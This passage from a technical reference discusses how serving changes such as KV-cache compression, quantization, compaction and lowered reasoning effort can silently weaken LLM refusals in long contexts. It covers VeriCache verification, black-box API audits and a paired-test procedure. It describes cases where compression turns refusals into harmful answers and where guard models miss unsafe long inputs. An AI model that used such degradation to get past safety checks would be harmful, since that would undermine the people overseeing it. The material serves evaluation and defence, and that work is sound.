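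A later fault arose in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared that reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. The bug did not affect the API, so a safety test that called the model through the API would have missed it. Users' complaints were again about forgetfulness and poor work rather than refusals.

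According to the same update, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium for about a month, after finding only a slight loss of intelligence in internal tests. Fu and colleagues found that the same change in GPT-oss-120b barely affected safety on short prompts but had a considerable effect at 64,000 tokens. It is unknown whether Claude reacts the same way, but a change in default effort is a good reason to repeat long-context safety tests.

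### Checking a compressed cache against the full one

An operator could avoid the effects of lossy compression by using the compressed cache only to make guesses. Yao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCache*, do this by adapting speculative decoding:

1. The model drafts a run of tokens, typically 20 to 50, from a compressed cache on the GPU.
2. The server loads the full cache from ordinary memory, and the same model checks all the drafted tokens in one pass.
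3. The server keeps the draft up to the first disagreement, puts the full-cache choice in that place and discards the rest.

Yao and colleagues' case for checking is that small errors add up over a long answer. They measure the difference between the full and compressed models' predictions with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. For an answer of T tokens,

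$$\text{KL}_{1:T} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}_t\right]$$

When KVzip, an eviction method, compressed the cache fourfold, the gap in log-probability between the full and compressed models averaged about 0.023 per token. Over 250 tokens the gap adds up to about 6, so the compressed model is roughly e^6, or 400, times less likely than the full one to write a typical full-cache answer word for word.

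Much of that difference may be harmless rewording, but it matters more when an answer must be exact. On a coding task with Qwen3-Coder-30B, the compressed model's word overlap with the reference answers stayed above 75% of its uncompressed level, while the share of correctly formatted code changes fell almost to zero. On a tool-calling task, exact function calls fell below 10% of their uncompressed level. For an agent, this could be a safety problem even if the model still refuses everything it refused before compression. The researchers give the example of a deletion command that loses the word "logs" and so no longer targets the log files.

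VeriCache generated text 1.9 to 2.7 times as fast as generation with the full cache in the main long-context comparison, which covered three models with each cache compressed to 20%. Combining it with a conventional drafting model raised the best result to 4.3 times. Compressed caches also use less GPU memory. In a worked example with ten requests to a 24-billion-parameter model, peak GPU memory is 64 GB, compared with 90 GB if the GPU holds all ten full caches at once. But the full caches still occupy 40 GB of ordinary memory, so the total stored cache is larger.

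When the model always picks the most likely token, the output is guaranteed to match the full cache's output, apart from hardware noise. For random sampling, a standard correction preserves the full-cache probabilities. Matching the full cache removes the differences between a short test and deployment that come from compression and its interaction with length, but not those that come from length alone.

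If the full-cache model fulfils a harmful request after 64,000 tokens of text, VeriCache reproduces that failure. It also doesn't address the effects of compaction, because both caches then hold the same summary. Nor does it cover approximate reuse, as in CacheBlend, though Yao and colleagues suggest that a similar check might work there.

The guarantee also requires the checking model to read the full cache. In Xu and colleagues' speculative-decoding experiment, the checking model's cache was quantized, so its refusals disappeared while the acceptance rate could still be high. VeriCache compares the compressed cache with the full one, so operators could monitor how often the two give different results in the first few tokens of an answer, where many refusals begin. The average acceptance rate would be less useful, because one changed token out of hundreds can turn a refusal into an answer.

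### What developers and hosts disclose

Compaction is one of the better documented serving steps, since Anthropic and AWS publish their default thresholds and let customers change them. But developers may already be replacing it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, earlier models relied on compaction when the context window filled, while the coding agent Codex now has a new way to preserve and retrieve context. Results for compaction summaries may not apply to the new method.

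System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, group safety results by type of risk or situation. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* compares models on difficult requests from production and from human red-teaming, including cases where the danger comes from the broader context. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 refers to multi-turn evaluations. Labels such as "production" and "multi-turn" are relevant to long sessions, but they don't specify how many tokens the model read, whether compaction had run or how precisely the server stored the cache. Readers need all three facts to apply the results to a particular deployment.

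Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes evaluations from before deployment, which can't cover later changes to the servers. Developers sometimes correct their cards. OpenAI (2026) revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, after finding that it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Anthropic revised a card covering Claude Fable 5 to describe a safeguard that can switch to an Opus model, so a user's answer may come from a different model than the one a tester meant to examine.

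API customers can check little of this themselves. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that they get limited metadata, such as log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. *IMMACULATE* (2026) adds that providers may have a financial incentive to quantize without telling anyone. That is a reason to want an independent check, though it is not evidence that providers do so.

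The rank-based test compares an API with a trusted copy of an open-weight model. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the API and several from the copy, then ranks the API's answer among the others. If the two systems match, the ranks should spread evenly. The test requires a trusted copy in the promised configuration, which outsiders cannot obtain for a closed model.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead compares answers to factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, including its repeatable mistakes. It found 7 of 28 endpoints statistically inconsistent with the model they were supposed to offer, and an audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. Because the method tolerates normal variation in deployment, it is better suited to detecting a different model than a different cache setting. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites a study that found output-based checks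 unreliable when a provider quantizes a model or substitutes another model for only some requests. *IMMACULATE* proposes verifiable computation instead, which could confirm that a provider ran the promised procedure but not that the procedure is safe.

### A procedure for paired tests

The following procedure is a synthesis made for this reference, not an established standard. The tester must be able to change the cache setting, so the procedure suits operators, outside evaluators with an operator's help, and anyone running an open-weight model.

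1. Record the serving state: the model and software versions, exact cache format (such as FP8 e5m2), eviction budget, compaction settings, reasoning effort, system prompt and filters.
2. Collect harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and requests that would break an operator's rule. Put them at the beginning, middle and end of several long texts, with lengths on both sides of any threshold at which the server starts to evict or compact.
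3. Run every prompt twice with the full cache and once with the served cache. The two full-cache runs show how often answers change through noise or random sampling.
4. Sort the answers into refusals, usable harmful answers, other coherent answers and broken text. People should read the flagged answers and a sample of the rest.
5. Count changes in both directions, including new refusals.
6. Test ability on the same texts, with factual questions and tool calls that need an exact format.
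7. Send some of the prompts through the live service, covering every group of servers, and repeat the test after each serving change.

For agents, the tester can replay a fixed history. If compaction has run, the tester can also check that the rules are still in the context, either in the summary or because they were pinned.

Step 5 gives more information than ConditionalFlip alone. Let b be the number of requests refused only with the full cache, c the number refused only with the served cache, and N the total. The change in the refusal rate and its standard error are

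$$\Delta = \frac{c - b}{N}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

For Mistral-7B at 4 bits, b is 50, c is about 44 and N is 520. The refusal rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.7 points, so these data are not evidence of an overall fall. However, about 94 answers (18%) changed. Compression would be the likely cause if two full-cache runs on a live server disagreed on only five requests, but it would explain few of the changes if those runs disagreed on about 90.

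The ability tests help interpret the refusal rate. If the compressed model stops refusing but still answers questions and calls tools correctly, it is probably more dangerous. If it fails at all three, the operator has to reject the setting anyway, and the refusal rate adds little.

### Costs and operators' objections

An operator that updates its servers every week can't run the full grid each time, because the input tokens cost about $24,000. A smaller repeat test could use two lengths (8,000 and 128,000 tokens), two positions and 300 prompts for each combination. Three runs of every prompt would use about 245 million tokens, or $980 at the same illustrative price of $4 per million. Reusing stored full-cache answers would cut this to about $330, but the operator would have to regenerate them whenever the model, software or hardware changed. A new cache format or a new model would justify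 running the full grid.

Operators that compress the cache because the full one doesn't fit in GPU memory can still test with the full cache. They can hold it in ordinary memory and load it in parts, provided that the model still reads all of it. This is slower than normal serving, but speed matters less in a test, and it needs fewer GPUs. Deterministic mode can help separate the effects of compression from noise, but an operator that serves customers without it also needs to run the test without it.

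Tests of the complete service would show whether its filters catch what the model gets wrong, but the operator should test the model without filters as well. *LongGuard* found that guard models also miss more unsafe text as inputs grow, so the filters may fail on the same long prompts as the model.

Privacy is a harder constraint. Real conversations are the best source of natural long contexts, but the controls that slowed Anthropic's investigation exist to protect users. Conversations from volunteers and recorded agent runs on invented tasks are reasonable substitutes, though they will miss some of what real users do.

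Publishing every serving setting could help competitors and help attackers tailor their prompts to the compression method. Anthropic says it does not usually share as much technical detail as its 2025 postmortem contains. Operators could instead give the settings to outside evaluators in confidence and publish a version label that changes whenever the serving state does, along with the date and results of the latest paired test.
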